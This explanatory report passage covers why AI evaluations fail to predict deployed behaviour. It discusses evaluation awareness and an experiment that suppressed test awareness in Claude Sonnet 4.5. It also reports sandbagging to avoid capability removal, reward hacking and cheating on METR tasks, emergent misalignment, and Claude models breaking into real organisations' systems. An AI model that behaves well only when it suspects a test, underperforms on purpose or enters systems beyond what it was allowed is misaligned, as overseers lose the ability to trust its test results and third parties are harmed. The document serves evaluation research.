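With invented numbers, take a model that suspects a test in 80% of test scenarios and 5% of real uses. It never misbehaves when suspicious and does so 10% of the time otherwise. The test finds misbehaviour in 2% of cases, while users meet it in 9.5%. The gap closes if the model suspects tests no more often than real use, or if suspicion makes no difference to what it does. (All this assumes that the tasks are the same in both settings.)

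A score can be valid even if the model recognises the test and its output mentions this. To show that this recognition distorted the score, researchers need to vary whether the model recognises the test while keeping the task the same.

### Whether models can tell

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, summarised tasks from records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had Claude models redo the tasks in a simulation, where another model played the user and made up the computer's replies. Then they showed a model one real record and one simulated record and asked which was the test. Most of the models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

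The team also asked models at the end of a task whether it was a test, using prompts from Needham and colleagues' *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). The models identified real and simulated records as tests at similar rates.

The models were much better at recognising a test when the simulated task gave them a chance to sabotage AI safety research. They often cited how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was to explain their answer. Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task itself. A better simulation can remove clues in the environment, but it can't do much about those in the task, because few people yet give models work in which sabotage would be dangerous. If such work becomes common, models may be just as likely to classify real tasks as tests, and the test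 would again be representative of real use.

Clues in the test environment can also be hard to remove. When AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment, the agent named the institute and identified one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial precautions.

Most conventional tests are far easier to spot than AISI's simulations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had fresh copies of GPT-5.2 classify records of the model's own behaviour. The copies labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of tests. Their reasoning mostly mentioned the format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations mislabelled as tests were students' homework or people trying out the model's abilities.

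Near-perfect recognition matters less for some of these tests than for others. One was AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems are easy to recognise as a test, but a model that recognises them still has to solve them. Capability scores can nevertheless be misleading. Apollo Research found signs that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed when the material it was given implied that a high score would lead developers to remove the ability being tested.

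Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activity between the paired prompts to get a direction, then scored new prompts by their position along it. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For all six open-weight models, AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

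This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the model believes it is being tested. The test prompts came from an honesty benchmark and the real ones from ordinary chats, so the method may have detected differences in style or subject instead. The result is also inflated because it comes from the layer where the method worked best.

### What models say unprompted

A model that can recognise a test often doesn't mention it. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness. The internal score was also a poor predictor of which prompts would produce such signs. Its correlation with them never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it did no better than the best random direction. Artificially pushing a model's activity towards the "evaluator" side did make it talk about tests more, so the internal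 signal can influence what a model says even though it predicts it poorly.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, reports a similar mismatch between how often a model mentions being tested and how well it can recognise a test. In AISI's scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors.

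How often a model says it may be being tested depends heavily on the test, so the rate means little without the scenarios that produced it. Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected on these grounds in about 13% of Anthropic's automated audits, while Apollo Research counted unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of its own evaluations. In the sabotage scenarios that Souly and colleagues used later, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% respectively.

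GPT-5 scored zero in the same study, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so the score is almost no evidence of whether GPT-5 recognises tests. Mentioning a test also doesn't show that a model has settled on believing it is in one. The models often raised the possibility, carried on, and later reasoned confidently as though the task were real.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

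Models rarely do anything harmful in the runs where they say they are in a test. The suspicion might restrain them, or the right answer might be most obvious in the most artificial scenarios, where a model would have behaved well anyway. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to find out which by changing the model's internal activity while keeping the prompts the same.

The researchers picked 14 patterns of activity that seemed related to test awareness. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", found with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona". The other four came from pairs of opposing statements, such as that a scenario was fictional or real. The researchers then suppressed one pattern at a time while the model worked through scenarios where it might misbehave, such as one where it could delete evidence against itself.

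| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaved, unaltered | Misbehaved, awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaved, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most | about 11% |
| 50 cases of research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent at most | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

On the synthetic temptations, most of the 14 features, when suppressed, caused either no misbehaviour or a rate between 1% and 5%. The 8–9% rate came from the most effective feature and probably overstates the typical effect. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features equally strongly. None of these caused any misbehaviour, so the effect does not come from simply disturbing the model.

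Anthropic concludes that awareness of being tested accounts for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Sonnet 4, which seems fair. On the synthetic temptations, the most effective suppression of that awareness brought back roughly three quarters of the old misbehaviour. On research sabotage it brought back very little, although the model had mentioned a test every time. The comparison is imperfect because Sonnet 4 may also have recognised some tests, and nobody suppressed its awareness.

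Suppression raised misbehaviour more in an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, in some cases past Sonnet 4's rate. In longer simulated conversations, the final model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and did not start pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. It suggests that recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient, though this could still make its test scores an unreliable guide to how it behaves outside tests.

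It is hard to know exactly what the researchers suppressed in this experiment. A feature for suspicious content may help a model notice a test, but it could also help it notice a fraudster. Without it, the model might cooperate with more harmful requests even if it had never thought about tests. Anthropic raised this possibility after a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, in which suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks this should not be so difficult to check. He also notes that, at least by some measures, the suppression reduced what the model said about tests more than it reduced the model's unstated awareness of them. The true effect could therefore be larger than measured.

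Evidence from other models is mixed. OpenAI found that its o3 model reasoned increasingly about tests and grading during training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, and that this reasoning influenced how often it misbehaved. The reasoning accompanied both good and bad behaviour, so awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. With Mythos 5, changing the model's stated belief about whether a target was real had little effect on its behaviour.

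### Newer models and results that testers could not use

Reading a model's words can miss many signs that it is considering whether it is being tested, as Anthropic's April 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview show. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, internal activity suggested that the model was privately considering a test in about 29% of transcripts. Clear internal signs appeared in 6.8% of individual turns, and a further 9.4% were ambiguous. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, but only 0.3% had both a mention and a clear internal sign. It therefore did not mention a test in about 22 of every 23 turns with clear internal signs. Most of the mentions also came without a clear internal sign, so neither measure can be assumed correct and used to check the other.

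In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 talked about being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than other recent models did, but results from Petri, the auditing tool on which AISI built its simulation, showed the opposite trend. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic seems confident the Petri result is wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, partly because monitors that read a model's reasoning miss whatever it doesn't write down.

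Some evaluators have set results aside because models appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said it was in a test, and Anthropic, quoted by Willison, says it does not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research gave awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess Opus 4.6. Setting such results aside is sensible, but nothing replaces the missing scores. Souly and colleagues did publish their finding that none of four models sabotaged safety research, but warned that a model might do so only when confident that it would not be caught.

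### Tests built from real conversations

Another approach is to make the test so similar to real use that the model has no extra reason to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models. OpenAI automatically removes identifying information, deletes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automatic graders check for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit checks for new ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

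Williams and colleagues compared these replayed conversations with real ones and with conventional tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

| | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |

If the labels reflect what the model suspects while it works, q − r is about −0.003 for the replayed conversations and about 0.95 for the conventional tests. The replayed set would then give nearly the right score even for a model whose conduct depended entirely on whether it suspected a test. The small difference for the replayed set is partly due to its design, because everything before the final reply is a real conversation, and GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. A new model with different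 habits might produce replies that stand out more.

Replaying conversations can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. After release, OpenAI established that its audit would have caught this beforehand, but by then it already knew about the habit. For GPT-5.4, the method underestimated the frequency of the same habit by a factor of 21. OpenAI attributes most of the method's largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

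Agents are harder to test this way because their work depends on files and websites that change, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to choose the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This rose to 49.5% once the simulating model could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A more capable judge might still notice differences.

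Replayed conversations contain only what people have already asked, so they are unlikely to include a model's first chance to sabotage a safety project. OpenAI also does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Testing for such cases still requires staged scenarios, which are the tests that models recognise most easily.

Unlike developers, outside evaluators cannot sample the conversations users have with a model, a problem discussed in *Bridging private deployment evidence and public AI evaluation* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside group could therefore get a rough estimate for ordinary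 chat without a company's help. OpenAI has not shown that public data would work for agents.

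## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, models had done well on the tests people relied on, then failed in a way those tests had not predicted.

| Case | What the tests had measured | What failed | Who noticed | How long it took | Is the cause known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash question | Knowledge and reasoning, usually in one wording per question | 42 of 53 models told the user to walk | People posting chatbots' answers online | Unclear, since the models were already in use | Partly |
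| Flattery in GPT-4o | Mathematics, coding, safety and users' ratings | The model praised bad plans and encouraged harmful ones | Some testers vaguely, then the public | Two days after the rollout finished | Mostly: combined changes to training |
| Goblins in GPT-5 | Not word choice, until after GPT-5.1's launch | The model kept mentioning goblins and gremlins | Users and a safety researcher | About four months from the first count to the removal of the main source | Mostly: a reward for playful style |
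| Emergent misalignment | Knowledge (MMLU) | Models trained on insecure code gave hostile answers on other subjects | Researchers, by accident | Unknown, but apparently nobody noticed before November 2024 | Partly |
| Medical advice | Knowledge needed for licensing exams | People with a chatbot did no better than people without one | Researchers running a trial | Over a year after the models came out | Mostly: details lost in both directions |
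| Office and coding work | Combined benchmark scores and automatic code tests | Models with equal scores did unequal work, and maintainers rejected about half of the passing fixes | Staff and maintainers grading by hand | Unclear | Partly |
| Claude break-ins | Hacking ability, and conduct in exercises that had a solution | Models entered real organisations' systems | Anthropic, searching its records | Up to seven months | Partly |

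No benchmark gave the first sign of any of these failures. How quickly people found them depended largely on who could see the output. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT when it began to flatter them, but nobody read the record of Claude's January break-in until August. A related problem is that models can recognise tests, which gives testers a reason to doubt good results.

### Inputs that the tests left out

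The simplest explanation is that the tests did not include the inputs on which models failed. This fits the car wash question, since few test questions depend on an object being at the destination, and the break-ins, since Anthropic had not tested its models in exercises like the ones that went wrong. The extreme case is a model with a backdoor, which misbehaves only when the input contains a specific trigger that ordinary tests are unlikely to include.

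The way researchers choose test items makes such gaps likely. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, the makers took all their items from readily available data. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks. For example, the AIME mathematics competition bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

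The proportions of different kinds of input in a test also matter, even when every kind is present. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ran 100 simulations, building 1,000-item tests by four sampling methods, including two that copied the mix of subjects in well-known evaluations. It found that changing the mix could reverse which of two models scored higher.

Missing inputs do not explain the flattery, however, because OpenAI's A/B test used messages from real users.

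### Scores that measured something else

Bean, Kearns and colleagues treat construct validity as how well a score supports the claims people base on it, so it depends on the claim as well as the test. MedQA is a reasonable measure of exam knowledge but a poor predictor of whether a chatbot will help a patient. MMLU did not detect emergent misalignment, but this was not a failure of the test, which is only meant to measure knowledge.

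For a benchmark to support a claim, its makers have to define what they are measuring, choose tasks that represent it and score the answers suitably. The medical exams failed in their choice of tasks, since their questions left out the conversation with a patient. The coding tests and GPT-4o's user ratings failed mainly in scoring. Automatic tests did not check whether a maintainer would accept the code, and a thumbs-up did not distinguish useful advice from pleasant advice.

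The review found weaknesses at all three steps:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but experts disagree about 47.8% of those definitions. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer.
- 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

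These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers papers only up to 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues still see a use for benchmarks. They consider GSM8K, for example, generally valid for school mathematics, and object only when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning as a whole.

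Researchers can also check validity against data. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, they should rank models in a similar order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings agreed fairly well among tests of the same ability, but among tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative.

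Weak agreement does not prove that these tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several separate qualities. BBQ, a widely used bias test, gives more reason for concern because its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new models, so a developer could appear to have reduced bias by improving the model's reasoning.

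The scoring method also affected the results. In the comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format (such as multiple choice) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

### Proxies that training or selection had optimised

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what a developer wants. It can work well until a model is trained to score well on it. This explanation fits the flattery and goblin cases best, because OpenAI rewarded user approval in the first and a playful style in the second, and the models produced more of whatever raised those rewards.

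Choosing among finished models can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot and picks the one that users rate highest. Let the rating be

rating = Q + F

where Q is how useful a version is and F is how much it flatters. If Q and F vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points each, the rating has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. With normally distributed ratings, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 5.3 points. Half of this comes from each part. The developer therefore gets a version that is about 2.6 points more useful than average and 2.6 points more flattering. The rating is a valid measure of usefulness to some extent, but relying on it to choose a model also selects for flattery.

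Benchmarks are proxies too, and the AI industry optimises for them. Bean and colleagues point out that even developers acting in good faith do this, because they keep the techniques that raise scores on popular tests. Hong and colleagues compare optimising for benchmarks to teaching a student to pass the SAT. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on tasks like those in the test.

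A model can also exploit a test while taking it. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

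Optimised proxies may also have contributed to the break-ins. Anthropic suspects reward hacking, though it could not identify a single cause. Proxies are a less natural explanation for the car wash answers, because people normally recommend walking short distances and models could have learned that preference from ordinary text without being rewarded for it.

### Solutions that training did not settle

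Training may also leave open which of several solutions a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models may still behave differently on other kinds of data.

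A small example shows why the usual test cannot tell them apart. Suppose a model bases its answer on two cues, a and b:

answer = w · a + (1 − w) · b

If a and b are equal in all the training and test data, the answer equals a for every w, so every w gets the same score. When the model is later given a case where a is 1 and b is 0, its answer is w, which the data never determined.

D'Amour and colleagues showed this effect by training 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. The researchers also trained ten copies of a model that detects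 eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Missing inputs explain why every image classifier did badly on pixelated pictures, but not why some copies with the same training did much worse than others. A developer who has tested one copy therefore cannot assume that another will behave the same way, even if their test scores match.

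Of the seven cases, emergent misalignment fits the explanation best, because a model can learn either narrow or general misconduct from the same insecure code. However, ordinary training favours general misconduct, so the outcome is less arbitrary than the differences between the image classifiers. The explanation applies only loosely to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because different companies trained them using different procedures.

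The two versions of Mythos 5 are a closer match, since their conduct scores differed no more than those of separate training runs normally do. Testing directly for underspecification would require training a leading model many times, which would be extremely expensive, so the evidence for current systems is mostly indirect.

### Systematic and erratic failures

A single model can also vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They divide a model's error into two parts:

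error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 (every mistake is consistent) to 1 (every mistake is inconsistent).

For a question that a model answers correctly with probability p, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0 gives

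1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Dividing the last term by the total shows that the incoherence on that question is simply p. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven of Opper's ten runs, so about 70% of its error was variance. The 33 models that never got it right scored 0 on the same measure. (For a whole test, the variances and the errors have to be added up separately before dividing.)

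Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, though about as accurate.

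Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' mistakes were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging is of little use once an agent has sent an email or published malicious software.

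From these results, the researchers expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear targets, and they expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

The flattery and goblin failures were among the more systematic. The reward had made GPT-5 mention goblins more often, although most of its replies still contained none. The car wash failure was systematic in most models and erratic in some. In the office work, models showed a systematic tendency to settle for their first attempt, but they also made isolated mistakes, such as GPT-6 Astra's badly chosen length limit.

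The break-ins were more consistent than expected for such long runs. Once Mythos 5 had begun its attack in the British test, it stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns. If stopping was the right choice, the incoherence at that point was 0.02. Like other results from resampling, this figure may exaggerate how consistent the model was.

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify as systematic or erratic. On the eight selected questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, which means at most 80% of the error was variance. Yet the "toxic persona" feature influenced many of the misaligned answers, so erratic behaviour can have a systematic cause.

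Medical advice is among the more erratic cases, because GPT-4o gave opposite recommendations to two people with the same scenario. Much of that variation came from differences in what people told the model, so a developer could ask it the same question many times and still miss it.

### Whether the cases are representative

Failures that make the news are a selected sample, because people share a chatbot's absurd answers and ignore the sensible ones. If 500 million people each sent ten messages a week and one reply in a million was absurd, there would be 5,000 absurd replies a week, enough for a steady supply of news stories.

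The objection is right about rates, because the spread of the car wash question online does not show how often models fail on everyday errands. Even careful counts depend on where researchers look, as the very different rates in Anthropic's first review and the British test showed.

The objection that these cases were selected for being striking is weaker against the claim that a high score does not guarantee good behaviour, because one clear counterexample disproves a guarantee. Some of the evidence also did not depend on anyone noticing a striking failure. The Oxford researchers assigned people to chatbots at random and would have reported a success in the same way. Epoch chose tasks that its staff do regularly, although it dropped one that models had learned to do well.

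Selection can also hide failures. An absurd answer is easy to share, but a user may never discover that a plausible answer was wrong. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. News coverage therefore probably overstates how often models fail in obvious ways and understates how often they fail without anyone noticing.

### Whether people had foreseen the failures

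Researchers had already recorded similar or milder examples of the flattery, the car wash answers and the break-ins. The weaknesses of benchmarks were also known. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that discuss problems such as poor construct validity, gaming and "unknown unknowns".

Some of the failures are harder to excuse because OpenAI and Anthropic knew that models sometimes flatter users or rationalise misconduct. But that knowledge did not let them predict when this would happen or how severe it would be.

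Emergent misalignment and the goblins are better examples of surprise. Researchers surveyed by Betley's team had not predicted emergent misalignment. Developers knew that rewards could have side effects, but that gave OpenAI no particular reason to count how often its models mentioned goblins.

### Whether benchmarks still rank models reliably

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, defends them while accepting most of the criticism. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks reliably rank models, but that the scores do not carry over from one dataset to another.

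In image recognition, models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data, to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If rankings are this stable, researchers can use a flawed test to find better methods, which helps explain why benchmarks have driven so much progress.

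Hardt acknowledges that this stability does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks for language models. One reason is that adding weak models can change the order of the leaders. Suppose an index averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with ranks that add up to 4, against 5 for B. If two weak models join and come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, and B takes the lead.

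Another reason is that developers prepare their models for different tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning 61 models on the same training data for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which can be converted into the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order. If there are no ties,

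share in the same order = (1 + τ) / 2

The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after the extra training, so the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. The method in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together without a separate training set.

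This is good evidence that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement. But none of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the result may not hold for the largest systems. The adjusted ranking also shows how good a model could become with further training, but most people use the model as released.

Rankings of models by their conduct are less dependable. Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, so the order depends on which quality the tester values. But some traits produce stable rankings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranked models by how susceptible they were to emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.80, although it was only 0.33 for one pair of datasets,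 on mathematics and medicine.

Hardt's defence works best for research, where the aim is to find out which method is better. An employer or a regulator often has to decide whether a model is good enough, which cannot be determined from even a perfect ranking. The two models at the top of Epoch's index were among the six that Hong tested, and neither met the standard for Epoch's own staff.

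## Can such failures be forecast?

Developers can forecast a new model's loss very accurately, but particular behaviours are much harder to forecast. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the model's size, training data and computing power together. Developers can fit this curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

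### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that smooth improvement in average performance can hide abrupt changes in particular abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. Any single task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly without much effect on the average. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

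Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. (Emergent misalignment is a different thing, since it comes from further training and not from greater size.)

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring could create the jump. Suppose an answer needs L correct steps, the model gets each step right with independent probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. Then

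accuracy = pᴸ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time answers a ten-step problem perfectly 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 90%, while the average number of wrong steps falls only from 1 to 0.1. If we treat each of GPT-3's sums as three independent digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit, which is a much steadier increase.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many corrections each answer needed, and the same answers then showed smooth improvement with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. On BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

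They did not claim that abilities never appear suddenly, and later work found cases that better scoring could not explain. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and performance still began to improve only once loss fell below a certain point.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for some of these jumps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add, starting from hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At some sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed, even when performance was measured with a continuous score. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only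 one model of each size, so they see a jump when one model falls in the failing group and the next larger one falls in the successful group.

The same thing happened when the team reset the final layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included some MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others scored close to zero. All the copies of a model three times as large learned the format. A forecast for such a task therefore needs to include both the chance that training succeeds and the score if it does. Developers cannot afford to train a leading model 80 times to measure that chance.

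Smooth improvement on individual tasks may be the exception. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed loss predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Scores on one common-sense test improved smoothly in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, although both groups trained models on the same body of text. More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the pre-training data stay the same.

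Both sides were partly right. The way tasks are scored explains many of the reported jumps, but developers still have to check whether performance on a particular task improves smoothly before extrapolating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as an open question which of the remaining jumps reflect real changes inside a model.

The dispute has little bearing on the seven cases, because few of them involved an ability that appeared as models grew. A researcher also has to choose a behaviour before plotting it. Ganguli and colleagues similarly noted that a behaviour may be unknown until someone happens to send the input that brings it out. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

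### What a clean test can rule out

A developer who knows which behaviour to look for can test for it directly, but a test that finds nothing leaves room for a great many failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the upper limit with 95% confidence:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

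If a model completes 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.03%, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens at most once in a billion replies, a developer would need about three billion tests with no failures.

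The true rate may be far below the limit. If a model fails once in a million replies, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of showing no failures, so a clean result barely distinguishes that rate from zero. At the same rate, a billion replies will contain about 1,000 failures.

The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. If 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails on 10% of those, the overall failure rate is at least 0.1%. That is more than three times the supposed maximum, and it means at least a million failures in a billion replies. The same problem arises if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, even if the test requests are identical to real ones.

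### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean test can still contain information about how close the model came to failing. If a model refuses a dangerous request, it may have had a one in a thousand chance of complying or a one in a trillion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these chances to forecast failures that their tests never produced. Their method has five steps:

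1. Draw a sample of queries, between 100 and 1,000 in most of their experiments, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability that the model's reply will show a particular bad behaviour. Testers can sample many replies and count, or calculate the probability of a specific harmful text directly from the model.
3. Keep the ten highest probabilities.
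4. Fit a curve that relates the size of these probabilities to how rarely such queries occur.
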